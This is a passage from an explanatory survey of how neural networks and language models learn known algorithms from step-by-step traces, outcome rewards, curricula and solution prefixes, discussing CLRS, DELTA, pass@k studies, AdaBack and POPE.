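examples, and that answers alone are enough. The length of the procedure does not appear. This matters for known algorithms, because most are short programs that can run for a very long time. There are about 2^1000 programs that fit into 1,000 bits. With ε and δ both at 0.05, about 28,000 answers are enough to pick out a program that is right at least 95% of the time, whether it runs for ten steps or a million. But the learner would have to find a program that fits all the answers, and there are far too many to try.

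Parity shows how steps can make such a search easy. The input is a string of n bits, and the rule has a secret set of positions. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can read the string from left to right and keep a running answer, which starts at 0 and flips whenever there is a 1 in a secret position. If the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, the input 1011 gives the trace 1, 1, 0, 1. The running answer flips at positions 1, 3 and 4, so the learner knows those positions are secret. The learner cannot tell whether position 2 is secret, because its bit was 0.

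Each random example with steps settles about half of the positions still uncertain. With 100 positions, ten examples leave an average of 0.1 unsettled. If the examples show only answers, the learner needs at least 100 of them to identify the set, because each answer is a single bit. A few more than 100 are usually enough.

The difference in computation is much larger for a neural network that learns by gradients. Any two secret sets give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that is wrong about only one position does no better than a random guess, and the network gets no sign that it is close. Averaged over all possible secret sets, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret has a relative size of about $2^{-n/2}$. For 100 positions this is about $10^{-15}$, far too small to detect among the random variation between batches. With steps, the network only has to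 learn whether a 1 in each position flips the running answer, and it gets separate feedback about every position.

However, parity is easy to learn with some other methods. Each answer gives a linear equation in which 1 + 1 = 0, and ordinary elimination quickly solves 100 such equations if all the answers are correct. Parity is hard for the network because the network learns by gradients.

Joshi and colleagues proved that a learner with the trace can learn linear thresholds in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Each token in the trace shows whether a weighted sum of known bits was above or below the threshold. This gives one linear inequality in the unknown weights for every step, and linear programming can find weights that satisfy them all. When the learner has only the answer, it does not know the bits that went into the later sums,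 because they depend on the unknown weights. Joshi and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time method can learn these rules from answers alone, assuming that a certain type of circuit is hard to learn. That assumption follows from standard ones in cryptography, such as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption.

### How the CLRS benchmark trains on steps

The CLRS benchmark tests whether these advantages appear in real networks. Veličković and colleagues, who designed it, considered the intermediate states fundamental to progress and typically crucial for success on inputs unlike those in training.

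The benchmark represents every problem as a graph. To sort the list 5, 2, 4, it makes each number a point, and the output is a pointer from each number to the one before it in sorted order. The 5 points to the 4, the 4 points to the 2, and the 2 points to itself. A network computes this in three stages, a design called encode-process-decode:

1. An encoder turns the information about each point into a list of numbers, typically 128 of them.
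2. A processor updates all the points at once by passing messages between them. It repeats this for as many rounds as the algorithm has steps.
3. A decoder turns the results into predictions. After each round it predicts the algorithm's current state, and after the last round it also predicts the output.

The network usually feeds its predicted state back into the processor for the next round. *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) describes how the trainer can sometimes feed back the correct state instead, a technique called teacher forcing.

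In outline, training reduces the sum of two kinds of error:

$$\text{loss}=\ell(\hat y,y)+\sum_t \ell(\hat h_t,h_t)$$

Here y is the correct output, $h_t$ is the correct state after step t, and the hats mark the network's predictions. The error function ℓ depends on the type of data. For a pointer, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right target. Training without steps uses only the first term.

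### Accuracy with and without the steps

*Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on all 30 algorithms, with test inputs larger than those in training. The comparison used three processors, which differ in how points exchange messages.

| Processor | Average with steps | Average without steps | Algorithms on which leaving out the steps was better |
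|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected message passing | 51.0% | 60.0% | 22 of 30 |
| Pointer graph network | 52.3% | 57.0% | 20 of 30 |
| Graph attention network | 44.7% | 49.5% | 16 of 30 |

Each average covers only three training runs per algorithm, and for graph attention the count was nearly even. Still, showing the steps lowered the average for every processor, and Mahdavi and colleagues left them out of training in the rest of their experiments.

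In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) suggest one reason why the steps had so little effect on the outputs. Recent networks received the original input again in every round, which helped more than predicting the states did.

They then found a way to make the steps useful, with a method called Hint-ReLIC. "Hint" is the benchmark's word for an intermediate state, and ReLIC is an earlier technique for images. The method relies on the fact that one step of an algorithm usually depends on only a small part of the data. For example, bubble sort begins by comparing 2 and 1 on both of the lists 2, 1, 3 and 2, 1, 5, 3, so the extra 5 doesn't affect the first step. It would if the list were 2, 5, 1, 3, because bubble sort would then begin by comparing 2 and 5.

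During training, Hint-ReLIC picks a step at random and adds items to the input that do not change the algorithm's behaviour up to that step. It then trains the network to represent the correct choice, such as a number's pointer, in nearly the same way for the original and enlarged inputs, and differently from the wrong choices. This training objective replaces the usual error on the predicted states. The additions teach the network to ignore irrelevant items, although the enlarged inputs have at most one item more than the largest training example. Bevilacqua and colleagues also gave the network every pointer in reverse, so that it had information at each item about which others pointed to it. This change alone raised the heapsort score from 32.1% to 49.1%, and the complete method raised it to 95.2%.

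Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, instead improved training without steps. Their network still feeds a decoded state back into the processor, but training does not specify what that state should contain. They also removed information about each item's original position wherever the output does not depend on it. In another version, they trained the network on pairs of lists whose numbers have the same relative order, such as (5, 2, 4) and (9, 1, 6), and required it to represent both lists similarly throughout the computation.

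The table compares these methods on a selection of algorithms. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 16 items and tested on inputs of 64.

| Algorithm | Predicting the steps | No steps, standard | Hint-ReLIC | No steps, improved | No steps, improved, with matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 75.3% | 77.3% | 92.7% | 90.7% | 98.7% |
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 68.5% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 98.7% |
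| Binary search | 74.6% | 93.2% | 89.7% | 85.3% | 87.1% |
| Topological sort | 87.3% | 84.3% | 96.6% | 94.6% | – |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5% | 57.6% | 76.8% | 66.4% | – |
| Floyd-Warshall shortest paths | 46.5% | 40.8% | 72.2% | 42.2% | – |

(The last two columns give the same scores for both sorting algorithms because a network that never sees the steps has only one sorting task to learn.)

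Training without steps therefore achieved the best sorting score in this comparison, 98.7%, against 95.2% for Hint-ReLIC on the best of its four sorting algorithms. CLRS scores count individual items, which understates the difference. If errors were independent, training without steps would sort more than 40% of the lists completely, compared with about 4% for Hint-ReLIC.

However, sorting was a favourable case. Hint-ReLIC beat the best of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's versions on ten of the 17 algorithms that both papers tested. Its largest advantage was on the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points.

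The 98.7% score also required some guidance beyond the right answers. The matched pairs show the network that only the relative order of the numbers matters, which is a fact about how comparison-based sorting works, though they do not favour any one sorting algorithm. Without the pairs, the score was 90.7%, with a standard error of about eight points over five training runs. With them, the standard error fell to about one point.

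### Why the theorems and the experiments can both be right

The theorems measure how many examples a learner needs to do well on test inputs of the same kind as those in training. On CLRS, Mahdavi and colleagues found that networks usually got almost everything right on new inputs of the training size, even when trained without steps, so adding steps could hardly improve those results. The networks failed on larger inputs, which the theorems do not cover.

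Some of these failures have little to do with guidance. The benchmark gives items equally spaced positions between 0 and 1. Mahdavi and colleagues took a network that performed depth-first search perfectly on graphs of 16 points and tested it on the first 16 points of a 64-point graph. The graph was no larger than before, but the network failed because all the positions now lay between 0 and 0.25.

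The theorems also assume that the learner can represent the true step rule. Altabaa and colleagues show that when it can't, training on the steps can lead to worse answers than training on answers alone. Suppose a network can behave in only two ways. In the first, it gets every answer right but reproduces the steps on only half of the inputs. In the second, it reproduces both the steps and the answer on 60% of inputs but gets 10% of the answers wrong. Training that counts errors anywhere in the trace selects the second, because its error rate is 40% rather than 50%, while training on answers alone selects the first. In an extreme case, no rule in the class ever reproduces the steps, so the traces can't help the learner choose among the rules.

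Hanneke and colleagues proved that the steps can be impossible to learn even when the answers are trivial. They constructed a class of rules for which a learner can predict the answer after any even number of steps without any examples, but cannot learn the answer after any odd number of steps, even from full traces. Their main theorem excludes such cases by requiring the class of single-step rules to have finite VC dimension.

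Graph networks can probably represent most of the CLRS steps at least approximately, but the prescribed steps may suit them badly. Insertion sort places one number at a time because an ordinary computer makes one comparison at a time. A processor that passes messages between all the points can compare every pair of numbers in one round, and each number's predecessor in sorted order is the largest number below it. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that a network trained without steps set almost all of its pointers to their final values in the first few rounds. The network trained on insertion sort's steps updated them more gradually, and its predicted states were often inconsistent with its final output.

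The scores fit this explanation. Predicting the steps lowered the score most on heapsort, whose intermediate states are more complicated than those of the other sorting algorithms. On Floyd-Warshall, where the network may have no equally simple parallel method, predicting the steps worked better than leaving them out, even without Hint-ReLIC.

Cai and colleagues' networks, described in the last section, learned from steps without these problems. At each step they received only the few values that step needed, so adding items to the input could not make a step harder. The CLRS networks receive every item in every round and have to learn which ones to ignore.

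## When can trial and error find a known algorithm?

An agent can learn by reward without traces, as long as its final answer can be checked. But it cannot learn from a success until it has had one, so whether it learns the algorithm depends largely on how likely it is to complete the whole procedure by chance.

### The chance of a first success

Suppose that a procedure has ten steps, that each step offers four options, and that only one sequence of choices leads to the right answer. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability

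$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

Its first success takes about a million attempts on average, and an eleventh step would raise that to about four million.

A small advantage at each step greatly improves the odds of success. An agent that already picks the right option half the time succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, and one that picks it three-quarters of the time succeeds about once in 18. Checks along the way also help. If a teacher confirms when the first five choices are all right, and the agent can continue from there, the random agent needs about 1,024 attempts for each half, or 2,048 in all. With a check after every step, it needs only about 40 guesses.

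Many real tasks are less strict. For example, an agent can sort a list through many different series of swaps, so a first success is more likely, though not necessarily with the intended algorithm.

### Why a batch of failures gives no gradient

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models by reward, compares several rollouts for the same problem with each other. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out what this means for hard problems. In a group of G rollouts, the rollout with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

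$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful rollout gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no gradient. With the ten-step procedure and 16 rollouts per group, a random agent would go through about 65,000 groups before one contained a success.

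Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether more elaborate methods get around this. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of a particular branch. On graphs with ten branches of length ten, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never produced a right answer. They tried ordinary reinforcement learning, two methods that score individual steps, and one that encourages variety among the attempts. All four worked on a graph with three short branches, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, but none raised the success rate above zero on the large graph.

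The step scores failed because both methods compare how often a model succeeds when it continues from before and after a step, and the difference is zero if every continuation fails. Prakash and Buvanesh then generated the continuations with stronger models that solved the large graph 65% or 85% of the time. At least half of the steps now had non-zero scores, but the model in training still failed, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

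Adding easier graphs to the training set solved the problem, with no change to the learning method. It was enough to make half the training set large graphs and the other half graphs with five branches of length five. Two other kinds of easy graph did not help on their own. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model learned to try two branches and then guess. When the branches had length two, it learned to look up a link in the list but not to backtrack. But the model did learn to solve the large graph when the training set combined it with all three kinds of easy graph, so nobody had to know in advance which kind would be useful.

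### A proof about short instances

A theorem in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why easier problems can matter so much. The theorem concerns a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on a task with two separate chains of points, such as A→B→C and D→E→F. The input lists all the links in any order, followed by a starting point, and the task is to name the last point in the starting point's chain. Starting from A, the right answer is C. The network writes one point at a time and stops when it writes the last point of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 if this last point is the right one, and nothing for the points in between.

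A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of sequential work before it writes each token. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of layers, some chains are long enough that a transformer that must answer immediately will fall short of full accuracy by a fixed margin. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and the widely believed conjecture that constant-depth circuits cannot solve every problem that logarithmic-depth circuits can. If the transformer can write intermediate points, a single layer is enough, because at each step it only has to find the link that starts at the current point and write down where that link leads.

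A high reward does not require this direct method. A network could wander mostly backwards along the correct chain, rarely cross to the other one, and still reach the right end eventually. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that such a network can earn nearly the full reward with arbitrarily long traces. Yet they prove that training leads to the direct walk if the data contains enough short instances, meaning ones that start near the end of a chain. For chains of n points, with a fraction c of short instances, each step is a correct forward step with probability at least 1 − ε after a training time of order

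$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

This holds for instances of any length up to n, including lengths that the training data left out.

The proof depends on what happens when the network jumps to a point that is at least two places nearer to or further from the end of its chain than the current one. After such a jump, the symmetry of the task makes both ends equally likely. If h is the chance of at least one jump during an attempt, and $S_0$ is the success rate of attempts without any, the overall success rate is

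$$S=(1-h)\,S_0+\tfrac12 h$$

Suppose that each step has a 10% chance of a jump, that every attempt without a jump ends correctly, and that half of the attempts with one do too. An attempt of five steps then succeeds 79.5% of the time. Reducing the chance of a jump to 9% raises this to 81.2%, so rewards reinforce the improvement. For an attempt of 100 steps, the same change raises the success rate only from 50.001% to 50.004%, so the gradient is almost zero.

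The network succeeds on half of its long attempts from the start, but whether it succeeds depends very little on how well it took the steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if every training instance starts further from the end than some fixed fraction of the chain, the network's behaviour stays practically unchanged for a training time that grows exponentially with n.

A teacher who adds short instances gives guidance about the procedure, even though the reward still depends only on the final answer. An instance that starts halfway along a chain is the same problem as one that starts at the beginning with the first half already done, which is also how solution prefixes work.

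The theorems apply to a single-layer network with simplified arithmetic, and training changes only part of the network. The network must also start with a slight preference for moving forwards over backwards. The proof that training succeeds requires a gap in the data between short and long instances, although the experiments worked without one.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained two larger models to find the value of a variable in a system of arithmetic equations. These problems are harder when the answer requires more reasoning. One model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, and the other had already trained on worked examples of easier problems of the same kind.

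| Problems used for reinforcement learning | Ordinary model, tested at difficulty 15 | Model with worked examples, tested at difficulty 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Test difficulty only | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| All difficulties up to the test difficulty | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Easier problems only (up to 10 or 17) | 91.6% | 78.7% |

Both models did better on hard problems after training on a range of easier ones than after training on hard problems alone. Training only on very simple problems also failed. When trained only on hard problems, these models did better than the theorem's network, since the ordinary one still got about half of the answers right.

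Ran-Milo and colleagues used a language model to check 100 correct solutions to a version of the task where the relevant variables formed a single chain. According to this check, 98 of them traced the chain back from the target and then calculated the values in order. Rewarding answers had therefore led to the intended procedure, at least in the successful attempts.

### Learning to search a hidden tree

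In the two-chain task, the agent can read the whole graph from the start. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an agent that has to explore. The agent starts at the root of a tree in which every point has either k branches or none, and one of the end points is the goal. At each step, it learns only where it is and whether that point is an inner point, a dead end or the goal. It can go down a branch or back up. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, while an impossible or repeated move ends the attempt with no reward.

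Depth-first search solves this task. The agent goes down until it hits a dead end, backs up to try another branch, and backs up further when all the branches at a point have failed. Yang and colleagues show that a small transformer can do this with two attention heads, which are parts of the network that look up earlier information. One head finds the branches the agent has already tried at the current point and makes the agent less likely to choose them again. The other makes the agent more likely to back up after a dead end.

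The agent begins by choosing moves at random. In a one-level tree with three branches at each point, its first move reaches the goal a quarter of the time. With four levels, it goes straight to the goal once in 256 attempts. Yang and colleagues therefore train it first on trees with one level and then on trees with two.

The first stage teaches the agent to return from a dead end and to avoid repeating a branch. It does not yet reliably leave an inner point after all the branches there have failed, so its success rate on deeper trees falls by about a factor of k with each extra level. The second stage uses two-level trees to teach this missing rule. The agent then finds the goal with probability at least 1 − ε in any tree up to a chosen depth L, although it has never trained on more than two levels.

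To handle deeper trees, the agent needs a number of second-stage updates that grows in proportion to $k^L$, because a longer search gives it more chances to make a mistake and it must be closer to perfect on two levels. In a simulation with three branches, Yang and colleagues used 1,000 updates on one-level trees and 49,600 on two-level trees. The results for trees of up to four levels broadly agreed with the theory.

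### Tests and search in place of traces

Both proofs start with short problems. A teacher can also divide a long procedure into parts and reward each part separately. Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues did this in AlphaNPI, which trains a Neural Programmer-Interpreter without traces (*Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, 2019).

The teacher supplies a library of programs to learn, arranged in levels. For bubble sort, one program moves the pointers back to the start of the list, another makes a single sweep, and a higher-level one sorts the whole list. Each program has one condition that must hold before it runs and another that must hold when it stops. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the second condition holds and 0 otherwise. It learns the lowest level first, and each learned program becomes a single action for the levels above, which shortens the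 sequence of actions the agent has to find by luck.

The agent also plans ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before each action. The network guides which actions the search explores and estimates how likely each position is to lead to success. Training then adjusts the network to favor the actions that the search favored and to predict the final reward more accurately, so it guides the next search better.

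Pierrot and colleagues trained two versions on short lists. One used loops for bubble sort and trained on lists of two to seven numbers, while the other used recursion and trained on lists of two to four. They tested both on longer lists, 40 of each length, with and without the search.

| Version | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 60 numbers | 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops, with search | 100% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
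| Loops, network alone | 85% | 85% | 40% | 10% |
| Recursive, with search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recursive, network alone | 70% | 60% | 35% | 10% |

With search, the recursive version did as well as networks trained on full traces. Without search, it sorted only one in ten of the longest lists, so it still needed search to carry out the algorithm reliably. Results without search were better on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pillars. After training with two disks, the network alone solved the 12-disk puzzle, which takes at least 4,095 moves.

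The library was essential for sorting. When the agent had only the basic moves and swaps, and trained on lists of up to four numbers, it sorted 42% of lists of four and 1% of lists of six, even with search. A test for a single sweep of bubble sort also guides the agent, because it reveals that the procedure works in sweeps. Pierrot and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as specifying what the agent should do but not how. AlphaNPI removed the need to record traces, but someone still had to know how the algorithm divides into parts.

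### The DELTA puzzles

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test of a language model that starts from zero in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They built a set of programming problems called DELTA, part of which adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a text-based programming language with new syntax and wrote new puzzles, so a model could not have seen the solutions. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape and choose what to do next, or add a colour to the end. In the HAS puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

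The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each (0% at pass@128). Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 HAS puzzles with three reward schemes.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail on the whole program | No progress |
| Share of test cases passed | Levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Share of test cases first, then pass or fail | Under 1% success for about 450 steps after the switch, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

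Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, so the agent made about 345,000 attempts during those 450 steps. Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term for when a network seems to make no progress for a long time and then quickly masters a task. The warm-up had made complete solutions common enough for the agent to find some and for the pass-or-fail reward to reinforce them, even though it had not taught the model to solve the puzzles.

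Partial credit alone probably levelled off because a wrong program can pass many tests. For example, a program that rejects every tape is right about all the tapes that lack the pattern. The pass-or-fail reward gives such a program nothing, but it is useless until some attempts succeed completely, and partial credit helped the agent get to that point.

This partial credit worked where the step scores in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment had failed, because it did not depend on any attempt succeeding. Tests run on the unfinished idea could show that one wrong program was better than another. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. The model initially produced the desired behaviour about 0.5% of the time, and training with a reward for complete success failed. A denser reward raised the rate to nearly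 50%. In a reasoning task with rewards that grew exponentially for each correct step, the rate exceeded 90%. However, a teacher who can reward every correct step already knows most of what a trace would contain.

Sun and colleagues tried to shorten the long wait before the sudden rise. Replaying up to three recent successful solutions to the same puzzle made the rise come earlier, but the model then improved more slowly. Also showing the model which tests it had failed, and letting it continue, made the rise come earlier too, but made training less stable.

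They also replaced partial credit with a curriculum of other puzzles. The model learned three basic families, then one of two intermediate families, and then moved on to HAS. After REGEX, where the program has to recognise repeated patterns, the model learned almost all of HAS. After COMPR, where the program has to read the colours as a binary number and compare it with a threshold, the model's pass rate on HAS stayed low. The two families were about equally difficult, but REGEX helped because it required a procedure similar to the one for HAS. A teacher needs to understand both procedures to predict this.

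Partial credit was not enough for the agent to solve a harder family of puzzles called PREPEND. The share of tests it passed rose slightly and then levelled off, but it never found a complete solution.

Another part of DELTA tested whether a learned procedure works outside the training problems. The model had to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving containers. After 300 training steps on the most basic problems, it solved 70–85% of new problems at that level, 50–75% at the next and fewer than 10% at the hardest. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills it had practised separately, such as handling a rotating container and a moving one. It almost never solved problems requiring a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball repeat the same path forever.

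### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen existing abilities?

Sun and colleagues conclude that rewards can teach a language model a procedure it could not carry out before. The opposing view is that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, making it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for sharpening. It compares models before and after training on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, at large values of k.

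A made-up example shows why k matters. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 3% to 40%, but average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50% because the trained model can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Six reinforcement learning methods gave similar results.

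The base models' late successes were mostly real solutions. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 very hard problems from one benchmark, and the base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of them. They also found that a base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning outperformed its base model at every k. This fits the view that demonstrations can teach a model procedures it would not find by itself.

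Later work supports parts of this case. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and saw pass@1 rise by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, a small drop equal to one problem in a test of 30. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the source of the gains in a model whose pass@1 on 120 competition problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, was enough to recover 35%.

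These results show that the base model could already write most of each solution. But they are also evidence against the simplest version of sharpening, in which training only makes the base model's most likely solutions more likely. Zhang and colleagues imitated this by sampling from the base model's probabilities raised to the fourth power, which did not consistently improve results on the competition problems. The trained model made a few important choices that the base model usually would not have made.

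By contrast, *KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning gave a search agent new abilities. After three rounds of training, the agent's better result from two attempts beat the base model's best result from sixteen. However, sixteen attempts may be too few to show that the abilities were new, since many of the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments overtook the trained ones only with more attempts. DELTA is stronger evidence, because the base model failed in all 128 attempts at each puzzle and the trained model succeeded nearly every time.

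Even DELTA does not show that the base model's chance of success was exactly zero. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so in principle it can write any solution, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct one. A "new" solution can therefore only be one so unlikely that nobody would find it by sampling from the base model. If DELTA's base model failed 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below about 0.03%. A rate of one in 100,000 would be consistent with that result and would still give a few successes in 345,000 attempts.

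The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they studied models with very different starting abilities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the base model already suits the task. In the theory of *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), the number of rewards and training steps that reinforcement learning needs also depends on the base model, and it stays polynomial when the base model's probability of a correct response is only polynomially small. When a model already solves many problems occasionally, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, rewards mostly make those successes more frequent. Rewards for complete success have no effect on a model that solves none of the problems, so any new ability has to begin with something other than those rewards.

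In DELTA, the guidance was partial credit or a related puzzle family, while Cai, Fang and colleagues used demonstrations. For each model, they identified problems it rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then continued training with rewards. They repeated this process three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain shows what rewards can do after a little guidance, but does not show that rewards alone would have found the same solutions.

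## What does a partial solution or a hint add to trial and error?

An agent that never succeeds by chance learns nothing from a pass or fail mark. A teacher who has a complete solution can change this by carrying out part of it and leaving the rest to the agent.

### Starting near the end

In the ten-step procedure with four options at each step, an agent that guesses needs about a million attempts for its first success. If a teacher carries out the first nine steps, the agent only has to guess the last one, which takes four attempts on average. Once the agent has mastered that step, the teacher carries out only the first eight. The agent now has to guess the ninth step but can already do the tenth, so it again needs about four attempts. If the teacher keeps moving the start back one step at a time, the agent needs about 40 attempts in all. For n steps that the agent guesses correctly with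 probability p, this method reduces the average from $1/p^n$ attempts to $n/p$.

This calculation assumes that the agent masters each stage before starting the next. If it gets each of the nine practised steps right only half the time, its chance of success at the last stage is ¼ × (½)⁹, or one in 2,048. The figure of 40 also covers only the attempts up to the first success at each stage, and a neural network usually needs many successes before it takes a step reliably.

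Salimans and Chen used backward starts in reinforcement learning in 2018. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models with a method called AdaBack, which adjusts the length of the prefix separately for each problem. If the average reward of the agent's attempts falls below a threshold, the agent gets a longer prefix the next time that problem comes up. Otherwise it gets a shorter one.

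One test of AdaBack used a fixed procedure. The input is a string of 16 bits. For each bit, the agent writes a bit of its own choice and then a check bit. The check bit must be 1 if the input bit, the chosen bit and the previous check bit (if there is one) include an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For the input 1, 0, 1 and the choices 0, 1, 1, the check bits are 1, 0, 0. An agent that guesses at random gets all 16 check bits right once in 65,536 attempts on average.

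The agent was Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, given 1,024 demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning taught it only the format, and ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards did not improve it further. With AdaBack, the fine-tuned model learned the task in under 700 iterations.

The demonstrations contained every step, but the network still had to learn which three of the many earlier bits determine each check bit. Amani and colleagues give a simplified explanation of why prefixes help. When the agent starts just before the last step, it tries both values of the last chosen bit in the same context, and the rewards show that flipping this bit flips the correct check bit. Finding the remaining two bits takes far fewer examples than finding all three.

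The order of practice also mattered. R3, an earlier method that mixes prefixes of all lengths from the start, reached a reward of only 0.8 on this task after more than 16,000 iterations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, R3 did slightly better than AdaBack, scoring 41.5% against 39.2% with a model of the same size. Amani and colleagues suggest that R3 benefited from cutting these solutions between steps, whereas AdaBack cuts them at random points. AdaBack did not help when a model could soon solve nearly all of its training problems without it.

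### How POPE uses a prefix

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, used a single short prefix for each problem and never moved it. Their method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration, has four steps:

1. Choose hard problems. Qu and colleagues took competition mathematics problems that their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had failed in all of 128 long attempts.
2. Find a prefix. Cut a human-written solution at evenly spaced points, let the model continue from each, and keep the shortest prefix that leads to at least one success. If none does, use a random prefix of less than a quarter of the solution.
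3. Put each problem into the training set twice, once on its own and once with the prefix and an instruction to build on it.
4. Reward correct final answers, and train only on the text that the model wrote itself. The prefix is never a target for imitation.

The table shows results on the hard training problems without any prefix. The model initially solved the easy problems in the last four rows about 30% of the time.

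| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Rewards alone | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Rewards with prefixes (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Fine-tuning on complete human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning on prefixes and the model's own correct continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| Rewards alone, 256 easy problems added | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| POPE, 256 easy problems added | 14.3% | 38.9% |
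| Rewards alone, 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| POPE, 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Rewards alone did better than might be expected on problems selected for 128 failures, because a model that solves a problem 0.6% of the time still has nearly an even chance of failing 128 times in a row. Prefixes added only two points to pass@1 but almost ten to pass@16, so they mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts. The gains on new problems were smaller. With 1,000 easy problems in the training set, prefixes raised pass@1 from 37.0% to 40.5% on one competition benchmark and from 61.9% to 62.0% on an easier one.

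Practice with a prefix teaches the model to finish from a promising intermediate state. Without a prefix, the model still has to reach such a state by itself, so it is not obvious why the practice should help. Qu and colleagues point out that reasoning models often go back over earlier steps. A guided attempt may therefore pass through states close to the start of the problem, which the model could also reach unaided, and the model then learns from rewards how to continue from those states.

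To test this explanation, they changed the instruction so that the model had to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning anything in the prefix. Compared with the original instruction, the model solved more problems with the prefix, but its pass@32 without the prefix was lower. Choosing an instruction only by success with the prefix would therefore have favored the one that taught the model less.

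### When easy problems slow learning

Adding easy problems to the training set made ordinary reinforcement learning worse on the hard ones. With 1,000 easy problems, pass@1 fell from 13.6% to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training tends to increase rewards on problems where the agent already earns some, and this hinders progress on problems where it earns none.

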